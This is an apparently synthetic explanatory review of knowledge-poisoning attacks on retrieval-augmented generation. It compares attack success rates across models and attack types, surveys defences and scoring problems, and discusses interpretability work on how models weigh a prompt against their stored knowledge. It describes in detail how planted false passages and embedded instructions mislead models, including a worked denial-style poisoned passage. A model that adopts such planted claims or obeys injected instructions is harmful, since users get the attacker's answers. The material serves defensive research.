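# Do findings about how language models choose between context and memory explain why some are easier to mislead with poisoned retrieval?

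## What would it take to explain why one model is easier to mislead than another?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages from a collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, finds the passages that best match the question, and the system adds them to the model's prompt. An operator can use RAG to supply recent or private information without retraining the model, but anyone who can edit the documents can also influence the answers. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants false passages in the collection so that the model gives an answer the attacker has chosen.

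Some language models adopt planted falsehoods far more often than others. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, have found components that tilt an answer towards the text in the prompt or towards what the model learned in training. The easily misled models may be the ones in which the components favouring the prompt are stronger. Finding such a component inside one model does not test this conjecture, and explaining why requires an example, some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

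### A question with a planted answer

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) uses the question "How many episodes are in Chicago Fire season 4?" The right answer is 23, and the attacker wants 24. The attacker gives a language model only the question and those two numbers, and the model writes a passage of at most 100 words. The passage opens with 24 as the episode count and adds broadcast dates. It then calls 23 a common misconception, attributes it to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one entry, and ends by citing updated network records. The attacker puts the question at the top to help the retriever find the document, then adds the document to the collection.

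A model whose training data covered the series well may answer 23 without any passage. Such facts make up its parametric memory, named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A prompt that contradicts one of these facts creates a knowledge conflict. The prompts used in experiments are usually much shorter than the Chicago Fire passage. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, put the sentence "The capital of France is London" before a question about the capital of France, and a model can then answer London or Paris. A model's context-following rate is the share of such conflicts in which it gives the prompt's answer.

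A poisoned question does not always produce a knowledge conflict. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the RAG system answered correctly before the attack, but the system could have taken the correct episode count, 23, from a clean passage rather than from memory. A model that has not memorized the count can only compare the planted passage with the other passages. *Architecture Matters* (2026), which compares RAG designs that all run on GPT-5-mini, warns that a correct answer under attack may come from recall rather than from weighing the retrieved evidence.

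### Retrieval and adoption

Studies of poisoning mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text has to meet: the retriever must return it, and the model must give the target answer with that text in the prompt. As probabilities, this becomes

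$$\text{ASR} \approx P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

*InceptionRAG* (2026), a later attack, maximises a product of this form. The equality is approximate because a model might occasionally answer 24 without the passage.

The weaker attacks that Zou and colleagues ran for comparison help separate two factors: whether planted texts are retrieved and whether they persuade the model. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the retriever passed five texts to the model. When the planted texts were bare copies of the question, they filled all five places, and the ASR was 0.03 on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries. Persuasive false texts without the question filled about half the places, and the ASR was 0.69. When such texts began with the question, they filled nearly all the places, and the ASR rose to 0.97. Most of that last rise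 presumably comes from retrieval, although Zou and colleagues suspect that adding the question can also make a text more persuasive.

How a model handles conflict can affect only adoption, because retrieval happens before the model runs. Two systems can therefore have an ASR of 0.60 for different reasons. One might retrieve the false passage 60% of the time and always adopt it, while the other always retrieves it and adopts it 60% of the time. Studies of attention heads will not explain the first system's ASR. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured retrieval and adoption separately across 432 configurations. The choice of retriever had the largest effect on whether poisoned text was retrieved, while the choice between the two language models tested had the largest single effect on ASR.

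Attack researchers often skip retrieval and give the doctored document straight to the model. Yin, Wang and colleagues object to this practice in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026). When they attacked a product-recommendation system end to end, about a fifth of the doctored documents in one setting were lost at retrieval. Their objection is fair when the goal is to estimate danger, because skipping retrieval can inflate the estimate. But skipping it is the right design for comparing models, because every model gets the same false passage, which fixes the retrieval factor at 1 and leaves only adoption to vary.

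A model that doesn't adopt the attacker's answer may have declined to answer. Pereira and colleagues count abstentions separately from correct answers and from the attacker's answers, and of their two models, the one that abstained less had the higher ASR. Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the relevant facts in the prompt with wrong ones. The model's F1, a score for overlap with the right answer, was 0.231 under a permissive prompt and 0.005 under a strict one, because under the strict prompt it declined to answer. A low ASR may therefore reflect caution about answering rather than a preference for memory over context.

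### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

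Attention heads are the units in each layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the Chicago Fire prompt, a head at the last token might pick up "24" from the passage and write to the residual stream in a way that raises the logit of 24. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its own result to the stream. Since the stream is a sum and the final scoring step is linear, a researcher can split the difference between two logits into contributions from every head and every other component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. These contributions can be misleading, because later components may erase what earlier ones wrote before it reaches the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this in a small four-layer model.

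The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which answer leads at that point. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and applying the lens at layer 20 to the state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In a poisoned prompt, the answer 23 might lead in the middle layers and 24 at the end. The lens shows what information is present at a layer, but not whether later layers use it.

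Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal state to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an internal state, then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one respect and replaces the matching state with the saved one. For example, the first prompt could contain the false passage, which gives 24, and the second a passage that gives 23. If the patched run moves towards 24, the copied state was sufficient to shift the answer. Copying the state from the second run into the first tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these are different questions with different answers, and that any result holds only for the kind of prompt in the experiment.

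Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero, replaces it with its average over many prompts, or scales it down, and then checks what the model does worse. The results can mislead because other heads may compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this restored about 70% of the lost effect.

Finally, steering means adding or setting a vector in the residual stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour. For example, Minder and colleagues could move models between the prompt's answer and the stored answer by setting the value of one direction in one layer.

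### Two models and one head

Patching, ablation and steering all compare a model with an altered version of itself. An invented case shows how little this need reveal about two different models. Let the margin be the logit of the context answer minus the logit of the memory answer, here the logit of 24 minus the logit of 23. If these are the only two answers possible, softmax gives

$$P(\text{24}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{margin}}}.$$

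A margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of 24 by about 2.7. Unlike a single logit, the margin can also be compared between models. A logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose model A has a margin of 3, model B has a margin of 0.5, and one attention head in each model contributes 2 points.

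| | Margin | Probability of the context answer | Margin without the head | Probability without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.62 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

An ablation study of either model would correctly show that the head matters. Yet the gap between the two margins is 2.5 points with or without the head, so whatever makes A easier to mislead lies elsewhere. It could be in other heads or in components that are not attention heads. B's weights could also favour 23 more strongly, in which case the difference comes from B's memory and not from how either model treats a passage.

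Reporting the effect in probabilities makes the comparison more misleading. Removing the head lowers the probability of 24 by 0.22 in A and by 0.44 in B, so the same contribution looks twice as large in the model that is harder to mislead. If each model always gives its more probable answer, A still answers 24 after the removal, but B switches to 23. Someone who expected a larger ablation effect to mean a more gullible model would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. Backup heads could distort the comparison further. If other heads in A restored 1.4 of the 2 lost points, A's margin would fall only to 2.4 and its probability to 0.92, and the removed head would seem hardly to matter.

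Suppose instead that the head contributes 3 points in A and 0.5 in B. Removing it reduces both margins to zero, so both models follow the context half the time. The gap disappears, which means the head does explain the difference between the models. The explanation depends on the head's contribution in A minus its contribution in B. We can't infer that number from how much A's behaviour depends on the head, yet most experiments on context and memory measure only the dependence within one model.

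How margins translate into attack success rates depends on temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Zou and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.1, as did Zhurekbay and colleagues wherever the provider allowed it. At that temperature, a margin of 0.5 already yields the context answer more than 99 times in 100, so A and B would both answer 24 on this question. Their success rates would differ only if, over many questions, more of A's margins were above zero. An explanation therefore has to account for the difference between the two models' distributions of margins, and a single striking prompt provides almost no evidence about that difference.

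### Four tests for an internal explanation

An internal quantity can explain why some models are easier to mislead only if it can be measured in every model being compared. Zhurekbay and colleagues attacked eight models, but five were available only through company interfaces that return answers without internal states, so heads or directions could not be measured in all eight. Comparing heads is difficult even between models with open weights, because the fifth head of layer 16 in one model has no particular relation to the fifth head of layer 16 in another. A researcher needs a rule for matching them that does not depend on the attack results. Comparing the margin also requires care, because models divide text into tokens differently. If a model splits numbers into digits, for example, 23 and 24 share their first token and differ only in the second.

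The quantity must also be stable across prompts. If rewording the instructions changes how the models rank, a measurement taken under one wording reflects that wording as much as the models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of outdated documents that override correct answers, gives reason to doubt this stability. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the outdated answer on 30% of questions under the most neutral framing and on 66% when the prompt instructed it to use the document. In the same study, a difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model reversed direction on another selection of questions.

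The measurement also has to apply to the kind of text an attacker plants. "The capital of France is London" contains one candidate answer, so a head that copies answers out of the prompt can only copy that one. The Chicago Fire passage contains both 24 and 23, with a reason to reject 23. A copying head could copy either number, so its strength alone does not determine which one the model gives. The denial also makes the attack more effective, since the average ASR fell by 17 percentage points when Zhurekbay and colleagues removed it and left only the assertion of the false answer. Real prompts usually contain several other passages too, some of which may give the right answer.

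Finally, the measurement should correctly rank the vulnerability of models that were not used to choose it, and it should do this better than simpler predictors such as model size and closed-book accuracy. Closed-book accuracy is how often a model answers correctly with no passage in the prompt. It may be hard to beat, and measuring it takes only a short quiz and no access to the model's internals. In the experiment with substituted facts, under the permissive prompt, F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could answer unaided and 0.006 on those it could not. This comparison is between questions rather than models, but it makes memory a serious alternative to any explanation based on how models choose between memory and context.

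Testing an explanation on fresh models guards against luck. Comparisons of internals tend to involve few models and many candidate measurements, since a model can have hundreds of attention heads or more. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a researcher who tries 1,000 measurements unrelated to poisoning should expect about eight to match the observed ranking exactly by chance.

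## How much do models differ when false passages are retrieved?

The attack in the Chicago Fire example is one of five that Zhurekbay and colleagues ran against eight language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. They drew 100 questions from each of three standard sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions need facts from more than one document) and MS MARCO (which comes from Bing searches). The system had answered every question correctly before the attack. They planted one passage for each question, and the retriever gave the model five passages in all.

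The five attacks differ in the kind of claim the planted passage makes. A plain assertion, the single-passage version of PoisonedRAG, states the false answer as fact. AuthChain supports it with fabricated citations to experts or institutions. CorruptRAG-AK presents it as a recent update that makes the right answer obsolete, and DenialRAG calls the right answer a misconception. Direct injection (PIA-direct) works more like an instruction than an argument. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions, in per cent:

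| Model | Plain assertion | Fabricated citations | False update | Denial | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 87 | 77 | 89 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 83 | 66 | 88 | 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 73 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 65 | 83 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 51 | 44 | 55 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 60 | 82 | 69 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 38 | 76 | 44 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 48 | 60 | 60 | 34 |

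All eight models got their passages from the same retriever, so differences down a column come mainly from how readily each model adopts a false claim. Differences along a row are harder to interpret, because a passage's wording also affects whether the retriever finds it. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), for example, plain assertions were often retrieved more successfully than the paper's own passages but usually misled the models less often.

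A plain assertion, the simplest kind of false claim, misled Mistral-7B on 68% of questions, about twice the 33% for GPT-4o. With 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098), so the 35-point gap is far too large to be chance. The other six models fall between 46% and 56%, and their order is mostly noise. Averaging over the three question sets cuts the margin to about 6 points and puts GPT-4o at 34%, GPT-5.2 at 54% and Mistral-7B at 67%.

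Newer models are not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all five attacks and on all three question sets. The gaps in these fifteen comparisons range from 5 to 55 points. Some are within the margin of error for a single result, but all fifteen are in the same direction. GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer less often than GPT-5.2 in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons and tied in the other.

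Zhurekbay and colleagues also compare the four cheaper models, which fill the top half of the table, with the four they class as frontier models. The frontier group had the lower average under every attack. The gap was largest for denials, where the frontier group averaged 53% and the cheaper group 84%, and much smaller for plain assertions, where the averages were 43% and 55%. The frontier models also differed widely from one another. Under direct injection, GPT-5.2 was at 94% over the three question sets and DeepSeek-V4-flash was at 37%.

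### Is there one ordering of models?

Whether GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 is easier to mislead depends on the type of false claim. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to fabricated citations and denials on every question set, by 9 to 20 points. GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable to false updates, by 32 to 34 points. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a direct contradiction against what it learned in training, but cannot use this to rule out a later change. This is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring how well each model answered without passages.

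Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* models, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here is the calculation for plain assertion and false update on Natural Questions. Rank 1 is the model that was easiest to mislead. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash tie at 49% under plain assertion, so they share rank 5.5.

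| Model | Rank, plain assertion | Rank, false update | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5.5 | 7 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 47.5, so ρ = 1 − 285/504 ≈ 0.43. The formula is only approximate when there are ties, but the exact value also rounds to 0.43. The ranking under plain assertion correlates much more strongly with the ranking under fabricated citations (0.79) and less strongly with the ranking under direct injection (0.34). On this question set, the attacks fall into two groups. Plain assertion, fabricated citations and denial produce similar rankings of the models, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.98. False update and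 direct injection form the second group, with a correlation of 0.75. No correlation between attacks in different groups exceeds 0.43.

These figures are rough because they come from only eight models. Two unrelated rankings of eight models will have a correlation of at least about 0.74, positive or negative, one time in twenty. The other two question sets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, provide a partial check. The correlation between plain assertion and direct injection stays low on both, at 0.37 and 0.31 respectively. The correlation between plain assertion and false update rises to 0.52 and 0.74, so the 0.43 on Natural Questions probably overstates how differently those two attacks rank the models.

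The ranking of models by how easily they are misled changes less between question sets than between plain assertions and direct injections. Across question sets, the plain-assertion rankings correlate at 0.82 to 0.93 and the direct-injection rankings at 0.77 to 0.87. Mistral-7B is the easiest model to mislead with a plain assertion on all three sets, but it is not among the five most vulnerable to direct injection on any of them.

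Models seem to rank in a fairly stable order for each of these two attacks, but the order is not the same for both. An internal measurement that gives one number per model and ranks the eight perfectly for plain assertion would therefore correlate with their ranking under direct injection at only about 0.3. A study that reports such a measurement has to specify which kind of attack it is meant to predict.

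### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

Direct injection may rank the models differently because it tests whether a model follows instructions in a passage, which it can do without accepting any claim about the world. Other comparisons of models also mix following instructions with accepting claims, or measure only one of the two.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families would obey a planted document that told them to give the same fixed reply to any question. Most models complied nearly every time, and larger models were no more resistant. The Qwen models behaved almost identically at every size, and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model was sometimes more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter one.

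Instruction-tuned models were generally more vulnerable than base models, which Chang and colleagues attribute to instruction-tuned models following malicious instructions more faithfully. That explanation is reasonable for attacks that contain instructions, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to accept false claims. Attack success rates close to 100% also make the models hard to rank.

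*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) covers thirteen attacks and compares ten models. Seven attacks aim for a particular false answer, two of them by using an explicit instruction, and the other six try to make the system refuse to answer. All ten models were substantially vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted markedly better than the rest, especially when the attacker wanted a particular answer. Since that category includes both false claims and instructions, Claude's overall lead could come from doubting false claims, ignoring planted instructions, or both.

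*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether models repeat harmful security advice from poisoned documents. A model may refuse to repeat dangerous advice even when it treats the advice as accurate, so the results partly reflect refusals. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 (46.7%), 8 each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4 (93.3%). A score of 7 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 70%, so the test is too small to rank the first four models. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-5.3 ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.3.

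In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about whether newer models believe false passages. They gave thirteen models a search tool and asked for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, while false search results promoted a product or service of the attacker's choice. Each model did 44 tasks seven times, once under each of six kinds of manipulation and once without any, for a total of 308 cases per model. An LLM judge decided whether the final answer recommended the attacker's choice. The attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

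Success rates varied widely with the kind of manipulation. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average, a single source with forged authority in 14%, several apparently independent sources that agreed in 25%, and a chain of sources citing one another in 37%. The last three are all meant to make a false claim look credible, and the thirteen models rank almost identically on them, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.92. This fits the close agreement between plain assertion, fabricated citations and denial in the DenialRAG results. Some models may well be consistently more ready than others to believe falsehoods that appear well supported.

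However, the ordering did not carry over to a different task. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's choice in only 0.8% of the main cases, but when Chen and colleagues asked for software add-ons to install, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated ones in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, rejecting a legitimate software framework in 8 of 10 cases with no attack. Some of its resistance may therefore come from a general tendency to reject claims rather than an ability to tell true ones from false ones.

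A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's lack of ability rather than good judgement. The attack in *InceptionRAG* relies on the model combining facts from separate passages to reach a false conclusion. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much older Llama-2-7B. *InceptionRAG* attributes the gap to smaller models often failing to connect the facts, though these two models differ in far more than size.

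Models also differ in how often they abstain. Pereira and colleagues compared two models and found that gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Scout. It abstained 8 points less often and answered correctly 9 points less often, so roughly half of the 17-point gap corresponds to the difference in abstention.

| Study | Models | What the attack tests | Result |
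|---|---|---|---|
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 8 | Belief in four kinds of claim; direct injection | 33% to 68% for plain assertion on Natural Questions |
| Chang and colleagues | 11 | Obedience to a planted instruction | Often close to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | False claims, instructions and forced refusals | Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted best |
| Thornton | 5 | Repetition of harmful advice | 46.7% to 93.3%, from 15 scenarios |
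| Chen and colleagues | 13 | Mostly belief in false recommendations; some instructions | 0% to 31.4% |

The percentages in the table are not comparable with one another, even where two studies test similar claims. One reason is that different language models wrote the false passages, and the choice of writer can affect the success rate more than the choice of reader. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions, plain assertions written by GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time and those written by GPT-4.1 succeeded 84% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, the success rate was between 81% and 84% for all four OpenAI models they tested as readers.

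Strong models remain vulnerable even when they can search freely for true sources. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one plausible false article at the top of the search results sharply reduced the accuracy of six frontier models, and the models hardly searched any more than usual.

### When a rejected claim counts as a success

Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, a rule they take from earlier work. Suppose a model replies that the season has 23 episodes and that the document claiming 24 looks unreliable. The model has resisted the attack, but its response still raises the ASR because it contains "24". This error probably affects denials and false updates most, since those passages discuss both answers and responses to them tend to do the same.

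String matching can fail in simpler ways. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced the false-update attack, points out that the target answer "no" occurs inside "I do not know", so a non-answer can be counted as a successful attack. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes how successful attacks can be missed when any response containing the correct answer is counted as a failed attack. This rule overlooks responses that present both answers as plausible, and those in which the false answer contains the correct one as part of a longer phrase.

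It is uncertain how much this matters. Zou and colleagues compared string matching with human judgement and found only a few differences. In one of them, GPT-4 said that the attacker's answer was true in an alternate universe. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much larger gap. They planted one plain assertion for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, with Llama 3 8B as their main model. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses, but an LLM judge found that only 35 endorsed it and was uncertain about 9 more. On Natural Questions, the answer appeared in 64 responses, and the judge found that 42 endorsed it. Response length could explain part of the disagreement, because a model that replies in a few words has little room to mention a claim and reject it.

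The overcount could change the rankings if its size varies between models, as it would if some discuss conflicting evidence while others just give an answer. The possible error is large enough to matter, because Dahal and Xiong's difference of 25 points on HotpotQA is close to the 29 points between the least and most vulnerable of Zhurekbay and colleagues' eight models under plain assertion on the same question set. Rescoring all eight models' responses for endorsement would show how much of that gap comes from overcounting.

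Thornton's results show that changing the scoring method can reverse how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-highest attack success rate of the five models when responses were scored by pattern matching and word overlap. When an LLM judged whether the responses were unsafe, Claude had the lowest violation rate, with one violation in 15 scenarios. GPT-4o had a slightly lower attack success rate than Claude but 13 violations.

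Replacing string matching with an LLM judge solves the problem only if the judge is asked the right question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the judge checks whether the response contains the target answer. This handles "I do not know" correctly, but not a response that mentions the target answer and rejects it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports different values under exact matching and an LLM judge but the same pattern of results, which is some reassurance that the choice of scorer need not overturn a comparison. However, that judge also counted any response that included the attacker's answer as a success, so the agreement is little evidence about the effect of rejected claims.

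### Defences change the ranking

Zhurekbay and colleagues repeated their experiment with five defences on six of the models, leaving out GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. Paraphrasing rewrites the question before the search. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of the retrieved passages. TrustRAG groups similar passages and filters out suspicious ones. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage or group of passages, then combines the answers. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge.

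Paraphrasing did little to reduce the attack success rate (ASR). RobustRAG reduced the ASR on Natural Questions to between 6% and 21% for every model and attack, and most of the differences between models disappeared. This is roughly the expected result when a single false passage can affect only a minority of the answers being combined. RobustRAG was less effective on HotpotQA, where some rates stayed above 40%.

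Studies disagree sharply about which defences work. Both Zhurekbay and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested plain assertions on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, and obtained these success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | Zhurekbay and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 62 |
| Paraphrasing | 48 | 62 |
| InstructRAG | 21 | 57 |
| TrustRAG | 43 | 5 |
| RobustRAG | 13 | 31 |
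| AstuteRAG | 21 | 58 |

The number of planted passages probably explains much of the contrast. Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one per question, while in Zhang and colleagues' experiment nearly all five retrieved passages were planted. TrustRAG's filter can detect a group of similar false passages, but such a group leaves the other defences few genuine passages to work with. Dahal and Xiong's tests support this. Counting successful attacks on HotpotQA by string matching, they found that TrustRAG did not reduce the number when they planted one passage, but cut it from 96 to 32 when they planted five.

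The scoring method also affects the results. With one planted passage, the number of string matches stayed at 60 when the TrustRAG filter was used, but the number of endorsements fell from 35 to 11. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 responses in which the attacker's answer newly appeared under TrustRAG, and 14 of them mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the evidence. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the filter often removed every retrieved passage, including harmless ones. With it, GPT-4o-mini answered 68% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 82% when there was neither an attack nor a defence.

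The InstructRAG results are the most informative for comparing models. Without a defence, direct injection on Natural Questions succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 50% with Mistral-7B. With InstructRAG's sceptical instructions, the rates were 16% and 46%, so GPT-5.2 went from being much easier to mislead than Mistral-7B to being much harder. AstuteRAG had a similarly uneven effect on denials, reducing their success rate from 69% to 8% for GPT-5.2 but only from 89% to 77% for Mistral-7B.

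GPT-5.2 could evidently avoid the attacker's answer in most cases, but did not under the ordinary prompt. Its high ASR may reflect how it interprets the task more than an inability to discount a passage. However, warnings do not help every model. When Dahal and Xiong added their own instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, the share of HotpotQA responses that endorsed the false answer rose from 35% to 61%.

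## What decides between a passage and stored knowledge inside one model?

GPT-5.2 became far harder to mislead when prompted to be sceptical, so the same weights can give a passage either a lot of influence over the answer or very little. Since 2023, researchers have searched small open models for what sets that influence. Much of the later work builds on three studies. Two found attention heads that push the answer towards or away from the prompt, and the third found a single direction in the residual stream that selects between the prompt and memory.

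### A memory head for capital cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) worked with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. They told a model something false, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals, plus a few alternative names. The model answered in a full sentence, which they counted as coming from the context if it contained London and from memory if it contained Warsaw.

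They could search Pythia's training text, so they also counted how often each name occurs in it. The models answered from memory more often when the country was common in that text. They were also less likely to accept a common city planted in the context. For example, they accepted Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for the others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar effect of familiarity in five newer models when the task explicitly involves the stored answer as well as the context. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of popularity lowered the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%.

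To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues split the margin between the two answers into one contribution per head, a technique they call head attribution. A head first produces a short result vector, $r_h$. Its own slice of the layer's output matrix, $W_h$, converts this into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The model's final scoring step holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it with the head's output gives the head's direct effect on that token's logit. The head's contribution to the margin is therefore

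$$\Delta_h = (w_{\text{London}} - w_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot (r_h W_h).$$

The value is positive when a head favours the prompt's answer and negative when it favours the stored one. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each prompt yields 384 values. The researchers computed them for 200 prompts, half answered from context and half from memory, and looked for heads that consistently favoured one source. They then rescaled these heads and kept the two that changed the answers most, a memory head in layer 15 and a context head in layer 19.

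Rescaling multiplies the vectors a head passes on by a number α. This changes how strongly the head writes but not which tokens it attends to. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the head is off. The best setting for the memory head was −0.7, which makes it write against the stored answer. If the head normally lowers the margin by 1 point, switching it off raises the margin by 1 point and setting α to −0.7 raises it by 1.7 points, ignoring any reaction from later layers.

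This flipped more than 80% of the answers from memory to context on the prompts used for tuning. Across all 62,992 prompts, the share of context answers rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised memory answers only to about 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), which steers models with a vector instead of rescaling heads, also concludes that inducing copying is easier than inducing recall.

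The memory head seems to handle geography, and several of the researchers' own results count against seeing it as the part of the model that resists false statements. When they decomposed the head's weights into the directions it can write in and converted those into words, one direction gave "Italian", "Naples" and "pasta", and another gave "Greece" and "Athens". They also applied the same rescaling to CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements on many subjects, such as which company makes a product. Context answers and memory answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

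The rescaling also changed the form of the answers. Unmodified, Pythia-1.4b began only 13% of them with "The capital of [country] is". It often produced nonsense instead, such as "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". With the memory head reversed, 91% of the answers began with the standard phrase, and 92% of those gave the planted city. Some of the increase in context answers may therefore come from the model repeating the prompt's opening sentence word for word. Yu and colleagues also suspect that turning the head down shifts the model towards copying. They found a head in layer 11 with similar effects but no recognisable subject, so the layer 15 head is not the only one that could be called a memory head.

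### True answers from suppressed copies

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts and a more repetitive prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model supplies the next word. The study used 10,000 such prompts for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and another 10,000 for the much larger Pythia 6.9B. GPT-2 small preferred the true answer (Apple in this example) on only 4% of prompts, and Pythia on 30%.

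The researchers applied the logit lens at every token and layer of GPT-2. In the early layers, the false answer showed up most strongly at the word "Google", and the true answer at the subject, "iPhone". By the late layers, both were strongest at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, so attention heads must have carried them there.

Each layer has an attention block, containing all its heads, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. To see which blocks tilt the outcome, Ortu and colleagues scored each by what it adds to the two logits at the last token:

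$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}} = \text{BlockLogit}(t_{\text{cofa}}) - \text{BlockLogit}(t_{\text{fact}}).$$

Here $t_{\text{cofa}}$ is the false (counterfactual) token and $t_{\text{fact}}$ the true one. The score is the block's direct contribution to the margin, just as $\Delta_h$ is for a head. For example, a block that adds 2.0 to the logit of Google and 0.7 to that of Apple scores 1.3. In GPT-2 small, the first five layers scored close to zero. Most of the contribution towards the false answer came from later attention blocks, although the last one scored about −0.8, which favours the true answer.

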